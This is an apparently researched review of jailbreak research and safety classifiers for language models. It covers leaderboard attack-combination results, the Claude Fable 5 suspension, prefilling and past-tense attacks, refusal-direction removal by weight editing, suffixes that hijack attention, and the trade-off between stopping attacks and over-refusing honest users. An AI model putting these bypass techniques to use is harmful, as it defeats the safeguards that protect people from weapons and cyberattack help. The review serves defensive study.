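Here *y*ⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token *j*, and each *v*ₕ is a learned direction that can detect a different sign of harm. Surrounding a passage with harmless text cannot lower the maximum.

The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's classification when its score was clearly high or low and sending the remaining 8% or so of cases to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

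### What had changed since Redwood's filter

Like Redwood's injury filter, these systems use a conservative threshold, accepting many false alarms so that they miss less. Redwood could reject more than half of all sentences because its system then sampled another. When a chat assistant refuses an honest question, the user goes without an answer, so Anthropic needed a classifier accurate enough to work at a looser threshold.

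Better language models made that possible. Redwood had needed people to check its attacks, but by 2025 a language model could write the forbidden examples, disguise them and grade the results, so Anthropic could produce training data in bulk. Anthropic's classifiers were also fine-tuned Claude models, far larger than Redwood's classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more disguises in that data.

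In one respect, instructions for making a weapon are easier to detect than injuries. A text can describe an injury in a single ambiguous clause, but useful weapon instructions have to be long and specific, which gives a classifier many chances to catch them.

Anthropic's standard of success was also lower than Redwood's. Redwood counted a single missed injury as a failure. In more than 30 reports from Anthropic's first test, testers got an answer to the easiest question with at least half the usual detail, but the defence still counted as a success because no method worked on all ten questions. This lower standard is reasonable if an attacker needs many answers in a row. It is less suitable when a single answer, such as a working exploit for a flaw in widely used software, can do damage.

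### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The first public crisis over a safety classifier concerned cyberattacks, and Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the general release of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. The company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

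Researchers at Amazon bypassed these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to immediately cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

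Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, the company says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8 and the user is told. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

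Retraining a classifier on a reported attack is a round of adversarial training, applied to the filter instead of the chat model. The 99% figure is for the reported attack, so it comes from a static test.

### Whether it was a serious jailbreak

Anthropic considers the finding minor. In its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique bypassed the classifiers only within their safety margin, where they block routine defensive work as a precaution. It distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak. It also concedes that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

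The government thought the finding serious enough to justify export controls, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* also gives a cybersecurity jailbreak as the White House's reason. There was a case for caution, because three days after launch officials had a report that outsiders could get past the safeguards the release depended on, and nobody could yet be sure what else the technique might unlock. Comparing the technique's outputs with those of weaker models shows how dangerous those outputs were, but not the most an attacker could have obtained. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, found no sign that the technique exposed the model's unique abilities.

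Outside specialists criticized both Anthropic and the government. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and co-authors describe the finding as an alleged and narrow jailbreak, which is close to Anthropic's view. But Gleave also reports that developers dispute the severity of what outsiders find, set their own timetables for updates and do not guarantee that they will act. On 26 June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the government to set up a clearer process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and responding in proportion.

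If Anthropic's comparison is right, the technique gave attackers very little help, and a worldwide suspension was disproportionate. But the government acted before that comparison existed and without an agreed way to rank jailbreaks.

### Scoring severity

Anthropic began drafting such a ranking with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. It scores four things:

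- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and class the finding as informational. They measure this gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects it.

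This rule would settle the Fable 5 dispute in Anthropic's favour. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding scores zero, however easily the researchers got past the classifier. The score is a sensible guide to how urgently to respond, but it is less useful as a warning, because a flaw in a safeguard would score low until somebody used it to get something weaker models could not provide.

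In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system, which grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. All three criteria have close counterparts in Anthropic's draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's system to CVSS, the standard method of scoring software flaws.

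### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Severity scores apply to one jailbreak at a time, whereas FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 compares whole systems by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from public sources rather than copied, because companies quickly patch exact copies. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example by presenting it as a gap in a document that the model should complete. The rest strengthen or disguise the request with additions such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

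They tested these combinations in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, and then half of 24 new ones. They tried each combination that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that area, and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of them. A set of three automatic judges scored the answers. Compared with human labels, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

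| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of finding and confirming one, outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

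The average is the amount the researchers spent on a system divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. The last column estimates the cost to an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, drops the weak ones early and stops after confirming a universal jailbreak in one area. It also accounts for many successful combinations being near copies of one another. Both figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating real costs.

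*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. The full report contradicts this, since it lists no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four systems. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the earlier Grok 4.3 but found none against Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, so its developer seems to have fixed only biology.

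For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, "held" means that none of the 1,500 combinations qualified as universal in any area. Either system may still have given some harmful answers, because a combination that worked on two-thirds of the requests would not have counted. The $14,200 is a statistical bound. If a set of combinations is expected to contain three universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%, so the researchers calculated the cost as though there were three, the highest number still plausible after finding none. The bound depends on how much they tested and does not measure how strong a safeguard is. In biology, it is the same for Grok as for Claude.

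All the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Several of the hardened models of 2024 had looked strong against static attacks and then failed against adaptive ones.

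The gap between the two pairs of systems is still informative because all four faced the same attacks, which produced hundreds of jailbreaks in one pair and none in the other. FAR.AI tested each service as a whole, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to classifiers. Attackers with more time and skill do get further. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards of every frontier system it tested, though doing so has become much harder.

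## Why trained refusals kept breaking

Attackers got past trained refusals with gibberish suffixes, hundreds of invented examples, polite persuasion and persistence. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, which have different implications for whether training can fix the problem. Better training should fix refusals if they broke because developers trained them badly, but it can only make attacks harder and more expensive if the cause lies in the task itself.

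### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) proposed two explanations in the same month that the GCG suffix attack appeared. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the first two aims. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and ordinary text rarely turns into a refusal after such an opening.

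The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues give the example of Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 from internet text, but safety training probably contains few requests written in it.

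The researchers tested attacks based on both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success for the attack, regardless of quality.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
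| Instruction to open with a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Most successful combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The greeting and the reversed rules served as controls. On GPT-4, both did much worse than the attacks they resembled, so the effect came from pushing the model towards agreement rather than from odd instructions in general. The combined attacks did about as well on 317 further requests that Wei and colleagues had not seen when they designed the attacks. The evidence for the two explanations is still indirect, because the researchers could not inspect how either model was trained.

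Requests encoded in Base64 rarely worked on GPT-3.5, which usually could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and sometimes answered. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, since every new ability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. Many-shot jailbreaking later fitted this prediction, because it depends on long context windows and skill at learning from examples.

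The competing-objectives explanation fits attacks that use persuasion or false claims of authority, including those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) adds some evidence, finding that safety declined after two later training stages, one based on preferences between answers and one that rewards verifiably correct answers. It suggests that simple right-or-wrong rewards can crowd out careful refusals. But competing objectives cannot explain the failures of Redwood's injury classifier, which was trained for a single task and had no separate goal of pleasing users.

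### The past tense as a test

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested refusals in plain English rather than an exotic format like Base64, and changed only the tense of the requests. They used GPT-3.5 to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people had done such things in the past, with up to 20 versions of each. They repeated the experiment with the future tense.

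| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |

GPT-4 judged these answers. Under a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. The number of attempts explains only part of the effect, since a single past-tense question worked 57% of the time on GPT-4o. Adversarial training against suffixes gave R2D2 practically no protection from past-tense questions.

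This looks like strong support for mismatched generalisation. Refusal training often carries over to other languages, but here it failed to carry over to the past tense. However, a question about the past can be more innocent than a request for instructions, and a model may have learned that distinction and applied it too widely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not tell whether the training data contained too few past-tense requests or whether the models treated questions about history as harmless. The second explanation is closer to the ambiguity that Zaremba and colleagues blamed for some failures of reasoning models.

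Fine-tuning closed the gap. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to refuse 394 past-tense questions based on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. The model could therefore learn to refuse past-tense requests from a few hundred examples, but somebody had to notice the gap before they could write those examples.

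### Training that changes mainly the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the fault in the answer instead of the request. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models from which developers had made them. Both versions processed the same 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written. At each position *k* in the answer, the researchers measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

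$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* with the subscript <*k* is the answer before token *k*, and *v* runs over all possible next tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, which means safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

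A model can look safe just because its answer starts with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the test requests. Starting its answers with an apologetic refusal lowered the rate to 2%, because in ordinary text, help rarely follows a refusal. The same opening lowered Gemma's rate from 85% to 1%.

The weakness follows from how the probability of a harmful answer *h* breaks down into its first token and the rest:

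$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The harmful answer almost never appears in a test, but an attacker who supplies the first token gets the rest of the answer 90% of the time. Standard training does little to reduce the second probability. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written next.

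Qi and colleagues tried to correct this with 256 unusual training examples. In half of the cases, the answer started with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then broke off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness, and compared Llama 2 before and after the extra training:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
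| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffixes, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffixes, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The extra training almost completely stopped the attack it was designed for and made the others less successful, but suffixes still worked nearly a fifth of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later reached a similar result by training in stages. Staged training suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, and the models better resisted attacks that supplied the start of the answer.

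The finding explains why GCG could work by optimizing only for an agreeing opening, and why a fake safety check at the start of the answer jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It may also explain why R2D2 failed, since its training acted only on the agreeing opening and one fixed refusal. It does not explain every jailbreak, because some of Claude Fable 5.1's harmful answers opened with a refusal or a warning.

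A model whose refusal behaviour is shallow can still contain information about harm deeper into an answer, even if it does not use that information to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart from these activations, and became easier to tell apart further into the answer.

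### Refusal as a direction in activation space

Looking inside models also showed how easily an attacker can switch refusal off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at several layers and token positions and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. If *r* is that difference scaled to length 1, the following operation removes it from any list of activations *x*:

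$$x'=x-r\,(r^{\top}x).$$

The product in brackets measures how far *x* points along *r*, and the subtraction sets that component to zero. Removing the direction at every layer stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga and gave yoga's possible dangers as the reason.

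Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, which cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edited models scored about the same as before on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. On HarmBench, the edit succeeded on 79% of requests to Qwen 7B. For Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 80% of requests, but on only 23% when Llama's standard safety instructions came before the request.

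A chat user cannot edit a model's activations, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues examined one GCG suffix on a small Qwen model. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with a harmless request, while random text of the same length hardly changed it. The effect involved attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but with the suffix present they attended mostly to the suffix.

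In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried each on 741 harmful requests. They traced the suffixes' effect to the few tokens that mark the change of turn between the user's message and the model's answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost all of a sample of successful jailbreaks failed. Most failed even when the researchers began the model's answer with words of agreement, so the suffix does more than get the model to start by agreeing.

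To measure how far a suffix takes over, they split what attention adds at the last of these tokens into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If *Y* is the total and *s* is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's share is

$$\frac{\langle s,\,Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^{2}}.$$

The score is the suffix's share of the total contribution, so it is 1 if the suffix accounts for everything. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing when they were used. Suffixes with higher scores also worked on more requests. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found that a suffix made for one request could work on many others. If the suffix leaves the request little influence at the point where refusal normally arises, the content of the request matters less.

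By rewarding this takeover during the search, Ben-Tov and colleagues made suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. Suppressing it in the model at least halved the attack's success rate. Activation Consistency Training also acts on the tokens that mark the change of turn, which may be one reason it was among the more successful trained defences.

Later research has complicated the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They found whole cones of them, meaning sets of basic directions that can be mixed in any positive proportions:

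$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

Adding any direction in the cone makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Researchers also found directions that work independently, so changing one leaves the effect of the others intact. An attacker therefore has several ways to switch refusal off.

Refusing is also partly separate from representing a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the two correspond to different directions in a model's activations. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This agrees with the signal found deep inside harmful answers, and it helps explain why Anthropic's and Google's probes can detect harmful exchanges from activations even when the model does not refuse.

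All of this work on directions used open models. Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for the leading commercial models or for models much larger than those they tested.

### Learning the attacks instead of the rule

Another explanation is that training on known attacks teaches a model to recognise those attacks and little else. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, which suggests it had learned to reject the format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, some other attack worked.

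OpenAI's models show the same pattern. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's stricter judge, old GCG suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, apparently because OpenAI knew about that attack and had dealt with it. Past-tense questions also worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, but they worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

A developer cannot list every possible attack, because attackers can combine techniques, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that a model can resist each of several attacks separately and still fail when they are combined. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that research on defences lags behind partly because an attacker needs only one way through.

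Adversarial training does sometimes protect against attacks it did not include, so this explanation is wrong in its extreme form. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers of many sizes against GCG suffixes. The classifiers also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. When they moved the adversarial text from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, more than the smaller ones did. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

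Generalisation therefore seems limited, though larger models can extend it. What the training changes may also matter. Shah and colleagues trained Phi-4-reasoning to repeat its original answers, which stopped every fixed jailbreak in the test but not an attacker trained against the model. Activation Consistency Training, which corrects the model's internal state instead, stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds. One plausible reason is that many differently worded jailbreaks disturb the same internal state, so correcting it covers more of them than correcting the answers does.

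This explanation fits more of the earlier cases than any other does. It fits R2D2, Meta-SecAlign and probably Redwood's classifier, but applies less directly to circuit breakers.

### What more compute buys each side

If developers cannot cover every attack, they might still make the remaining ones require too much effort to find. Howe and colleagues measured this on two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, so success was easy to define.

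Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. In classifying film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in classifying spam, one model was easier to attack than another less than one-fiftieth its size. Niloy and Rahaman also found no consistent relation between size and robustness in seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

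Adversarial training did help. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool whether or not they had succeeded, and trained on the pool mixed with ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

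The researchers then asked how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the relation was roughly a straight line, so that

$$A\propto D^{\,s},$$

where *A* is the attacker's compute, *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training and *s* is the slope. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. If it were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much on training would only double the attacker's costs. When both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained.

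Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues estimate that if this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They extrapolate from classifiers and one training method, and note that searching for attacks in a model's activations might improve the slope for the defender. The slope also doesn't account for how often each side has to spend the compute. A developer trains a model once, while this attacker had to spend compute on each input separately. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, because once one attacker has found it, everyone else can reuse it.

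### The limit set by over-refusal

Developers could stop most attacks by making a model refuse far more, but honest users would bear the cost. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fine-tuning shows how quickly it can rise. They varied the share of past-tense refusals in the training data and tested the models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects:

| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
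|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones varies between models. The model trained with 2% refusals did better than Llama 3 8B on both measures, and the researchers expected more data to improve the trade-off further. But the two kinds of refusal do seem linked inside models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal, such as refusing unsafe requests and declining tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off.

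Part of the trade-off arises because honest and malicious users can send identical prompts. Harmless requests are also far more common. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse about 100 of them for every harmful request it receives. Anthropic's first classifier prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be used in a real product.

### Proofs that alignment or filtering must fail

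Two groups have tried to prove that some failures are unavoidable. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a blend of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Training can make α, the weight of the bad source, very small. But a prompt shifts the weights, because each sentence typical of the bad source makes that source a likelier explanation of the text so far. Wolf and colleagues assume that every such sentence adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence β. They prove that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source, and that it needs no more than about

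$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences, where ε is the gap that remains. Because of the logarithm, cutting α by a factor of 1,000 adds only 6.9/β sentences. From experiments with Llama models, the researchers estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, these values give a prompt of between one and seven sentences, even though the largest of them corresponds to an α of about one in ten trillion.

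This reasoning resembles Arora and colleagues' account of how examples in a prompt can undo training, and of the earlier cases, it fits many-shot jailbreaking best. Wolf and colleagues also tested it on Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as a prompt. The ordinary chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences.

The theorem assumes that real models behave like such a blend, which Wolf and colleagues leave to future work to establish. It would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, although nobody knows how to verify that. Under the theorem, safer models may require longer prompts, so limiting prompt length could help. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a company can still add a separate classifier that blocks the answer, however the prompt has affected the model.

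Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on such filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. They construct a model that solves the puzzle and obeys the instruction, and prove that no filter that runs much faster than this model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, provided that innocent prompts are varied and the filter has to accept them.

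They prove a similar result for filters that read the answers. For any model, they can construct a second model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe on their own. Wei and colleagues had argued more informally that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

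These proofs show only that dangerous models can exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof is contrived, but reply that flaws that look artificial can turn out to matter. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum weakness that people had considered theoretical. However, the proof's assumptions exclude the newest filters, because Anthropic's and Google's probes read the model's activations. The result about answers also requires harm that no efficient filter can recognise, but an expert can usually recognise instructions for a weapon.

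### Faults in training and lasting limits

Shallow training is the clearest example of a fault developers can fix, since a few hundred well-chosen examples made a large difference. Developers can also fix gaps such as requests phrased in the past tense, once somebody finds them, and can stop training on weak or outdated attacks. These faults explain much of why attackers so easily broke the models of 2023 and 2024. They are also consistent with later results, in which fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 but adaptive attacks still sometimes did.

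Competing objectives are harder to classify. Developers can change how they reward a model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. But an assistant has to follow unfamiliar instructions to be useful, and an attacker can always try to disguise a harmful request as one.

Some limits would remain even with excellent training. Identical requests can come from people with different intentions, developers cannot test every input, and people who have a model's weights can remove its refusals themselves. None of these limits determines how much effort an attack on a company's own service requires. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that training can make attacks harder, though in their experiments attackers who increased their compute at the same rate as defenders still had the advantage.

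## How clear and how fast the negative result was

Whether refusal training and adversarial training failed depends on what they were supposed to achieve. Some people hoped trained refusals alone would stop a determined attacker, and the evidence has refuted that. Redwood hoped adversarial training, done well enough, could bring a model's worst-case failures close to zero, and whether it can is still an open question. Fairly good evidence supports the more modest claim that trained components in a layered system can make attacks take a lot of effort.

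### What a single jailbreak can refute

The claim about refusals covers every possible input. If *M* is a refusal-trained model and *a* is an attack, the claim is

$$\forall a:\ a \text{ fails against } M.$$

One working attack is enough to refute the claim that a model is robust to jailbreaks, and anyone with access to the model can check the attack by running it and reading the answer. No number of failed attacks can prove the claim, because the next one might work. A few weeks of testing could therefore settle the question even though years of successful use could not. Davies reports that his team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test. Many of those models also had filters, but a successful attack still had to get past the model's refusals.

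The claim about adversarial training has a different logical form. With *T* for a training method and *M*ₜ for the model it produces, it is

$$\exists T\ \forall a:\ a \text{ fails against } M_T.$$

Breaking one method doesn't show that other methods would fail. R2D2's failure showed that R2D2 was inadequate, but a supporter of adversarial training can always reply that better training would have worked. dmz made much the same point about Redwood's project in 2022.

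Tests cannot confirm this claim either. For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no change to an image within a small fixed limit will alter the answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see little hope of comparable guarantees for language models, because nobody has formally defined the harm to prevent or set a meaningful limit on the attacker's text. The claim remains open, although nearly every trained defence that outsiders have attacked hard has failed badly.

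The claim about layered systems is that they make jailbreaks expensive to find, so one jailbreak refutes it only if that jailbreak was cheap to find. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak in either of the two strongest systems it tested, which supports the claim. But refusals may contribute little to that cost. When Anthropic measured its layers separately, the classifiers provided nearly all of the protection. The evidence is stronger for classifiers trained on attacks than for the chat model's own refusals.

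Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness if the attacks were strong. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a way to spot image defences that only appear robust. A white-box attacker, who can read the network's weights, should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, who cannot. If black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, the white-box test was probably too weak.

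FAR.AI based its minimum standard for safeguards on this asymmetry. According to Timm and colleagues, a system that fails the standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations of attacks on the leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched on 29 July 2026, but on 3 August Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had made the model help with cyberattacks.

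### Quick refutations, slow learning

Individual results came quickly. Redwood began its project in August 2021 and published its reassessment about 13 months later, on 17 September 2022. The paper was out by 21 August 2022, when AXRP released its interview about it, so the reassessment followed at least 27 days later. Zou and colleagues had a reliable automated attack on refusal-trained models by late July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

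The hardened models lasted even less time. Other researchers broke R2D2 within about two months and latent adversarial training within one. Attacks using the weights broke circuit breakers within one month, and attacks using conversation broke them within two. Meta-SecAlign lasted about three months. These intervals run from the defense's publication to the attack's, so the attacks themselves may have taken only days.

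Researchers were much slower to change how they tested defences. In October 2025, more than two years after the first suffix attacks, Nasr and colleagues could still find 12 published defences to retest, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Proper testing found the failures quickly, but many of the people proposing defences had not done it.

### Whether image classifiers had already given the answer

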